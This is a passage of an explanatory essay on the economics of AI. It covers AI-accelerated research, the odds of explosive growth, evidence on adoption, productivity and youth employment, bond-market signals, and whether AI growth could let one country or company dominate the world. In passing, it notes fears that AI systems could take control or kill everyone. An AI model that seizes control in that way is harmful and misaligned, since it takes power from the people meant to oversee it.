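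On these numbers, AI progress isn't accelerating on its own, but the feedback could still be large. At 9% a point, every 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. If AI had made the engineers only twice as productive, the total would be about 1.4 times. So AI could greatly speed up a company's research long before the process could run without more people and chips.

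The threshold estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs now grow much faster than assumed in the estimate while algorithms improve at the old rate, each unit of research achieves less and the threshold rises. But Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to be worth more than the last, which would lower the threshold. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Two of the group said in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration is a very loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

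Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's share to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt. Experiments could be another bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, so doubling the number of AI researchers may add little if they have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its models.

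*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed to complete each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If one generation of AI took six months to build, the next three months, the next six weeks and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If each took at least a month, because training and testing can't go faster, there could be at most twelve. Twelve generations in a year might still change AI radically, so ruling out infinite growth makes little practical difference.

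Faster progress in AI research might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. AI could become very good at making programs run faster, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at running a hotel. The acceleration would then barely affect GDP. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover methods that help with everything else.

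There is also a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue or investment, and that money pays for the chips and data that make the next models better. This is already happening inside AI companies, and it doesn't require AI to raise national output first. But customers or investors have to keep paying, and the companies need somewhere to put the chips. The Economist counted at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

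### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30%, assuming that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Both figures are judgements, and the models support them less than their algebra makes it seem. No economy has ever grown by 30% a year for long, so both forecasts apply formulas far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

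Most objections to explosive growth are about what would stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is enough land and energy for output to rise at least a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. They also point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year for long periods, so a society can build factories and roads several times as fast as rich countries do now. But China was copying technology developed elsewhere, and it could buy machines from other countries, whereas a whole world growing at 30% would have to make all its own.

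Some researchers think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth because the rewards for allowing it would be so large. Their example is Britain, which once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that countries won't restrict the technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. If every country required a human doctor, judge or teacher, those jobs would remain bottlenecks even if AI could do them better.

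Slow automation is a more serious obstacle. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, which is extraordinary but well short of explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take more than 30 or 40 years once AI has a noticeable effect on the economy, and they expect growth to be fastest at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. They admit that automation could take longer if general-purpose robots are hard enough to develop.

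They also warn against treating the obstacles as independent. Unreliable AI, legal restrictions and clumsy robots would all leave some tasks to people, and each would hold back growth more if the elasticity of substitution were low. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were a third, output could rise no more than eightfold, even if workers moved freely. An eightfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 11% a year.

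The formulas treat tasks as separate, but firms also need someone to coordinate them. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and co-authors suggest that AI's economic effects depend on two thresholds. Once AI becomes competent at individual tasks such as writing and coding, wages and prices may change gradually while industries keep much of their structure. If AI agents also learn to coordinate with each other well enough, firms could grow in new ways, and employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

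This fits the bottleneck model well if coordination is an essential task. A company might use AI for every report, program and design and still be limited by how many projects its managers can supervise. Once AI could supervise them too, the company could expand as fast as it could buy computing power. A long period of modest gains would therefore be a poor guide to what happens once AI can do that last task. Nobody has shown where that threshold lies or how close current agents are to it.

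## How widely AI is used and what it has done to output and jobs so far

About two in five American workers use AI in their jobs, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, but it has barely changed the national statistics on output and employment. This can happen when many people use a technology, but only for a small part of their work. According to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, economists need to know how widely people have adopted AI, how intensively they use it, and how much more they produce when they do.

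### Who uses AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about use in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that firms had been using AI in marketing, finance and administration without counting it as production. Most of the increase in late 2025 therefore reflects the new wording rather than a surge in adoption.

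The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. Because large firms use AI more, the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms use AI without this weighting and 32% with it.

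Surveys of workers and executives give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, in which 78% of the American firms used some kind of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) takes its 86% figure from Goldman Sachs, which surveyed only graduates of its own training programme.

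These figures can all be right. A worker may use a chatbot without telling her manager, and a company with 10,000 employees can count as a user if one department has a subscription. The executives' survey also covered older machine learning, such as software that sorts data. The broadest figure is OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. That figure is unaudited, and someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

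The fairest way to compare AI with earlier technologies is to start each one when the public could first use a practical version. The table therefore starts electricity with the first public power stations, the internet with the first popular graphical browser, social media with Facebook, and generative AI with ChatGPT. The 1899 electricity figures come from Paul David, and the date for factories comes from Rinehart (2026), who testified to the US Senate's banking committee. The internet and social media figures come from Pew Research Center surveys.

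| Technology in the US | Start | Early figure | Time to reach half | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | 1881 | 3% after 18 years | about 44 years | Homes with electric lighting |
| Electricity in factories | 1881 | under 5% after 18 years | about 39 years | Share of machine power |
| Internet | 1993 | 14% after 2 years | about 7 years | Adults who go online |
| Social media | 2004 | 5% after 1 year | about 7 years | Adults who use any site |
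| Generative AI, users | 2022 | 41% after 3 years | not yet in this survey | People who use it for work |
| Generative AI, hours | 2022 | just under 6% after 3 years | not yet | Share of work hours |

Generative AI has gained users faster than any of the others, but it was also the easiest to start using. A household that wanted electric light in 1899 needed a power line and new wiring, while almost everyone who tried ChatGPT already had a phone or a computer and paid nothing. The starting dates are also debatable. The internet took about 31 years to reach half of American adults if the count starts in 1969, when engineers connected the first computers of its predecessor.

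The rows for factory power and work hours are more comparable, because both reflect how much work a technology is involved in. The share of work hours that involved AI after three years was as large as the share of factory power that came from electricity after 18. But a motor that supplied 5% of a factory's power did 5% of the work of driving its machines, while someone who uses AI for an hour may still do most of that hour's work herself.

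### How much of the work involves AI

The figure for work hours comes from Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on a San Francisco Fed analysis. If people who use AI work average hours, they use it for about a seventh of their working time, or a little under six hours of a 40-hour week.

That share limits how much AI could have raised output. If AI made people 25% more productive in 6% of their hours, total output would be 1.5% higher. If it doubled their productivity in those hours, output would be 6% higher. Both estimates are high because they don't account for anything else that holds up the work. They also cover the whole period since 2022, so the effect on growth in any single year would be smaller.

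Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. According to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the four-country survey personally used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it. Among the small businesses that Goldman Sachs surveyed, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

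Growth in use has been uneven too. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported in late 2025 that 12.6% of working-age American adults used generative AI at work every day, up from 12.1% a year earlier. In another survey, the share of Americans who used it at work at all fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. The lull didn't last in the surveys that track individuals, where the 41% in November was up from 31% a year before. The daily figure is still a better guide to productivity, because people who try a tool once a month can double the number of users without changing how anyone works.

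### Investment and revenue

Spending on AI is much easier to see in the economy than the use of AI. The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* reports a Bloomberg estimate that AI-related capital spending could pass $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027. American investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% between July and September, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

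This spending raises GDP even if nobody uses the data centres productively, because GDP counts a new building or machine as output. But much of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys $10 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but he didn't deduct imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) deducts them and finds that AI-related spending still added meaningfully to growth in 2025 and early 2026, though imports offset much of it in some quarters.

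Revenue is harder to measure. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025 and quoted a JPMorgan Chase estimate that investors would need about $650 billion a year to justify the $5 trillion that technology companies planned to spend by 2030. Reaching that in five years would require revenue to grow about 67% a year. Figures for individual AI developers usually come from the companies or from leaks, and are often one good month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they are not audited annual sales. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) confirms at least that these companies have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

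However, $650 billion is only about 2% of American GDP, and much of it would come from other countries. Investors could therefore make their money back if AI became a very large industry, even if it changed the economy far less than the industrial revolution did. They could also lose money even if AI transformed production, because competition might push prices down and leave customers with most of the benefit.

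### More code, but little more software

Software is the best place to follow a gain from one task to a finished product, because programmers' tools record nearly every step. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which are batches of code that colleagues check before adding them to the main program. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

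The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14 to 18%. Neither result is statistically firm, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice.

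The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that programmers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI systems reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The extra reviewing is an example of Frey's verification tax, and the company avoided part of it by having AI check AI-written code. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is encouraging, but badly designed code can take years to cause trouble.

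The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. Developers gained about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Banks and governments run on much older code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three types of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work beside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

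| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at nearly every stage where people still have to decide, check or coordinate. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, even lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If an entire economy worked like this, unlimited output in half its tasks would raise total output by at most 26%, as long as workers stayed in their old tasks.

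They also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, most clearly in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. Perhaps the extra apps are poor, or customers haven't found them yet. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. A 30% rise in releases looks small compared with 17 times as much code, but it would be impressive in almost any other industry.

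Most executives outside software see no gain from AI. In the four-country survey, 89% said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. If all of that came from the other 11%, their average gain was about 2.6%. American executives in a survey by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds were more positive, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. The measured gains deserve more weight, because people tend to think well of a tool they have just paid for.

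### What the productivity figures show

In early 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI had begun to show up in national statistics. Output had grown quickly while officials had revised job growth down by 403,000, so he estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he called the data noisy and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

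Brynjolfsson's figures relied on 3.7% annualised growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the official estimate on 20 February was 1.4%. Mint's article on the missing boom used the lower number and estimated that productivity grew about 1.9% for the year, just below the long-run average. It adds that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in almost a third of years since 1950, so one such year is weak evidence of a boom. In March, after a large upward revision to the data, Alex Imas sided with Brynjolfsson in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. It is too early for a confident verdict because further revisions could change it.

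Productivity also rises in a boom for reasons unrelated to technology. A restaurant serves more meals per waiter when it is full than when it is half empty. Economists therefore prefer series that adjust for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. Heavy investment can also raise output per worker before anyone works more efficiently. According to Mint, research at the San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once it excluded the effect of investment.

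Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board published a review of the evidence in November 2026, having completed most of it in June. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity so far appears small, and that the recent rise in growth mostly predates the spread of generative AI. That timing is a serious problem for Brynjolfsson's reading. They still think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity. They also find that AI has already affected prices enough to raise headline inflation, through demand for memory chips and other data centre equipment and through more expensive software.

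If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres, grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026. Across the whole economy it grew by 2.17%. The information sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so its latest growth was about six points above average. If the sector makes up about 5% of the economy, those six points add around 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

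Some of that increase may come from selling AI rather than using it. A data centre employs few people and earns a lot when demand for computing is high, so its output per worker would jump even if nobody else in the sector worked any faster.

Comparisons across industries give mixed evidence on whether AI has raised productivity. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed they are to AI and found that productivity trends in each group had stayed fairly consistent over time. Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* describes an analysis which found that productivity growth had sped up most, compared with each industry's own 2015–2019 trend, in the industries where workers said AI saved them the most time. That comparison is better than a simple ranking by exposure because it allows for industries that were already growing fast. It still can't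 rule out that the most dynamic firms adopted AI early and would have sped up without it.

### Fewer jobs for the young

The clearest change in employment is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. The most exposed occupations therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others.

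About half of that gap therefore comes from growth in the other jobs, so the gap does not mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of entry-level jobs. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Many technology firms hired too many people in 2021, and higher interest rates discouraged hiring after that. But the gap persists when they leave out technology firms, and it has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, long after interest rates peaked. The decline is concentrated in jobs where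 people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Interest rates can't easily explain that pattern, so AI probably accounts for some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

Other studies are divided. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) note cites one by Johnston and Makridis, which used American data up to 2024 and found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. In another, Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young workers, but some of those trends may have begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours by 2024. Some of these results are compatible, since a company can hire more people in total but fewer graduates, and data that end in 2024 miss the agents that can finish long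 programming tasks.

Hiring fewer juniors may also do harm that only shows years later. According to an Atlanta Fed report described by Realtid, people learn a profession by doing routine junior work. A law firm that lets AI do its trainees' research saves money immediately, but in ten years it may have too few experienced lawyers to check the AI's work.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have another explanation for weak early figures. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and invent new products. This work creates something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in a J shape.

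Productivity figures can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterwards. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI, so it sells only 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year everyone returns to production, and the new procedures let them make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started.

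*AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) cites some direct evidence for the curve, a Census Bureau paper that found it among early users of AI in industry. Messer expects generative AI to reach the upward part in five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers. He founded an AI company, so he has an interest in that forecast.

The J-curve can explain low productivity only if firms are actually making the hidden investment. Realtid reports that researchers at the San Francisco Fed see few signs of the sweeping reorganisation that earlier technologies required. AI is in use for about 6% of working hours, so shallow use is a simpler explanation for the flat figures than a dip caused by reorganisation. Most firms seem to have made little of the hidden investment, which also weakens Brynjolfsson's claim that the American economy is already moving from investing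 to seeing the returns.

Low early numbers fit all three views of AI. On the small-scale view, the gains will stay modest. On the gradual view, the economy is roughly where electrified factories were in 1899. On the large-scale view, the big effects will come from systems that can replace workers, whereas most of the data describe workers who use AI as a tool. In the bottleneck models, growth also speeds up late. The figures are evidence against predictions of an economic upheaval by 2026.

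Tracking hours of AI use and output together would provide better evidence. If AI were used in 30% of working hours and productivity still grew at its old rate, it would be hard to attribute the lack of faster growth to shallow use, and the view that AI matters only as much as social media would look much stronger. If productivity rose steadily with hours of use, the dispute would shift to how far use could spread.

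### What forecasters and bond markets expect

Most professional forecasters expect nothing unusual soon. In August 2026 Bloomberg surveyed up to 85 economists, who expected the American economy to grow at an annual rate of 2.5% in the third quarter and 2 to 2.2% in each later quarter through 2027. The first official estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, but strong consumer spending accounted for part of the surprise. American executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 2.3% over three years, or less than 0.8% a year, which is about the size of the gain from the computer boom and far too small to be transformative.

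These forecasters give a central estimate when surveyed about next year's growth, so they have little reason to think about unlikely outcomes. An economist who saw a 10% chance of explosive growth in the 2030s could give the same answers.

Long-term interest rates might reveal more, since investors lose money if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard formula describes the first case:

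real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

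American 30-year inflation-linked government bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025, so investors were not expecting 30% growth. The yield was below zero in 2021, but rising government debt and the end of very cheap central bank money are enough to explain the increase. Heavy borrowing to build data centres would also push rates up, whether or not AI turned out to be transformative.

Bond prices are a much weaker test of the view that transformative AI is merely possible. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will have either killed them or made them so rich that a bond's payment is worth nothing to them. The bond should then lose about 10% of its price, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. At a 50% chance, the yield would rise by 2.3 points. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but the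 effect of a 10% chance would be almost impossible to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates.

Some people who expect transformative AI might push interest rates down. A programmer who thinks AI will take her job in ten years has a strong reason to save as much as she can before then. If enough workers did the same, their savings could offset much of the upward pressure on rates from investors who expect to get rich.

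## Whether economic growth from AI could turn into dominance

If AI brought growth on the scale of the industrial revolution, it would probably reach some countries first. The countries that industrialised first went on to rule or coerce much of the world, and people who expect transformative AI often fear a repeat. Some also fear that AI systems could take control, a risk that industrial machines did not pose.

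### From factories to gunboats

In 1750 China and the Indian subcontinent made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, and Britain made about 2%. By 1900 Britain made more than twice as much as the two combined. The shares below are the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, as they appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
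|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |

A country's share can fall simply because others grow, but Asian industry seems to have shrunk relative to its population as well. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. Between 1750 and 1900, Britain rose from 10 to 100, while China fell from 8 to 3 and India from 7 to 1. The textbook calls the data far from perfect, but Britain went from manufacturing about 1.25 times as much per person as China to more than 30 times as much, which is too large a change for bad records to explain.

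Industrial Britain first harmed other economies by selling cheap goods. India was a major exporter of textiles in the early 18th century, but *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* reports that its foreign sales had disappeared by about 1850, and that Indian producers had also lost many of their customers at home. British industry also made better guns and the engines for steamships, and the government could borrow cheaply to pay for them because it taxed a growing economy.

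All of this happened in the First Opium War. British merchants were selling Indian opium in China illegally, and in 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain sent a fleet that included the *Nemesis*, a shallow-hulled iron steamer that could go up rivers against the wind and tow sailing warships. In 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut a main supply route to Beijing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. A further treaty fixed China's tariffs at a low rate, so military power opened the market to more cheap goods.

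Britain won this war even though China probably still manufactured more goods. Bairoch estimates that Britain's manufacturing output didn't catch up with China's until 1860. Total output mattered less than what British industry could make and whether the navy could deliver it. A country may therefore be able to dominate others without producing most of the world's output.

The conquest of India fits the story less well. It began with the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before Watt had patented his engine, and the subcontinent's share of world manufacturing was already falling when Britain's was below 5%. In *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005) attribute the shrinking of Indian industry to the decline of the Mughal empire and changes in climate, as well as to British competition. Industry greatly increased Britain's power over India,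 but it can't have been the original source of that power.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant without fighting anyone, by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Take a country with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the position of the United States. It produces a third as much as all other countries combined. To reach 90% of world output it would have to produce nine times as much as they do, so its output must grow 27-fold relative to theirs. The time this takes, using natural logarithms, is:

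years = ln 27 ÷ ln[(1 + its growth rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate elsewhere)]

| Its growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 74 | about 220 |
| 20% | 15% | 26 | 77 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | about 22 |

At ordinary growth rates, a country would have to keep its lead for longer than the United States has existed as an industrial power. The last row is alarming, assuming such growth is possible, but it requires every other country to keep growing at 3% for 22 years while the leader's output rises about 55-fold. If the others also reached 20% growth after ten years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 61%, or at 42% if they reached it after five.

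Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country's economic lead could widen by itself. Once AI can do all work, a country can use its output to make more AI workers, so its growth may speed up as its economy gets bigger. In his simplest model, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Suppose one group of countries produces 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest produce 40% and grow at 4%, and each group's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. If the groups don't trade or copy each other, the larger one has 69% of world output after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. By then it is growing 150% a year, and about eight months later the formula gives infinite output. Some limit would stop this growth before then, but the larger group might already be far ahead.

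Trade makes this much harder for a single country. If the United States acted alone with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. He suggests the United States could pass half on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%.

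The comparison with Britain is generous. America's share of world output is already about a quarter and can't rise eightfold, so the 70% figure requires American output to rise eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain did something similar, but from a very small base, and its share of world manufacturing never passed a quarter in Bairoch's figures. That share then fell as the United States and Germany industrialised.

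The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, and he thinks a country might accept this if growth were fast enough. Regaining the old level would take 37 years at 3% growth, six years at 20%, and 19 months if output doubled every year. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible. But the leader would depend most on foreign chipmakers in the early years, before fast growth had made independence easier, and the countries that supplied it would have good reason to use that leverage.

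### How long a lead would last

Davidson regards imitation as the best objection to his argument. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leading country had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast. AI has been easy to copy so far. He notes that when OpenAI announced its first "thinking" model, even a published graph helped others reproduce it.

Kapoor and Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that rival states can match the best AI within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

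A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader is growing. Suppose the other countries follow the same path as the leader but start three months later. If output doubles every year, the delay raises the leader's share of total output from 25% to about 28%. If output doubles every month, the same delay raises it to 73%. Software might improve that fast, but the stock of factories, power stations and robots has never grown that fast. Davidson has estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AI could do any intellectual task, though he thinks it could eventually double within weeks.

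A copied model is also of limited use without chips. A country with the same model but a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many copies. So export controls on chips could preserve a lead that secrecy about software would not. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such controls a modest way to keep a lead in innovation, but far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from others.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This may be true of research methods, but the leading country would presumably want to sell its inventions, and foreign engineers could learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

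Davidson also argues that because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, American AI companies would make the most money by selling advice to foreign manufacturers. German manufacturers, for example, would then build the new robots in Germany, and the next generation there too. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

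### Inventing a technology or using it widely

Even a country that kept its inventions to itself might gain little from them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pull ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, whoever invented them. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says Britain's famous cotton mills mattered less than the slow spread of iron machinery through all the other trades, which France and the Netherlands managed less well.

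Japan is Ding's most useful case for thinking about AI. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics would make it the world's foremost economic power. It didn't. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that the United States used computers across far more of its economy because it had many more software engineers and computer scientists.

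Ding has only a few cases, and they differ in many ways. Japan, for example, also had a banking crisis and an ageing population in the 1990s. But his evidence is a good reason not to judge an AI race by who has the best model. It also suggests that winning such a race brings only a modest advantage. Britain in 1880 and the United States in 1900 were the world's largest manufacturers, yet each made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

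Davidson could accept all of this and reply that AI would be different. In Ding's theory, a country can't spread even a very good technology without enough engineers. An AI system that could do an engineer's job would fill that gap. If it could do so anywhere, lagging industries could catch up quickly both in the leading country and in its rivals. If the leader controlled access to the system, it could cut off other countries' access to skills that used to spread slowly through universities.

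### A company instead of a country

Companies have ruled territory before. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army for about a century, until the British government took over in 1858.

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that one AI company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then enough factories and machines to put the AI's thinking to use. He estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company somehow acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled its capital every month, it could pass that total in nine months, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. At his own estimate of a year per doubling, it would take about nine years, and rivals would probably have broken the monopoly long before then. He later added that the company might have much more capable AI than he had assumed,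 which would make the faster growth more plausible.

A government would also have strong reasons to step in, since a company with that much industry could make weapons. The East India Company lasted partly because Parliament found it useful and kept renewing its charter. But an AI company could have a great deal of influence without outgrowing anyone. If hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on its systems, it might gain that influence just by threatening to withdraw them.

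### Why steam engines never ruled anyone

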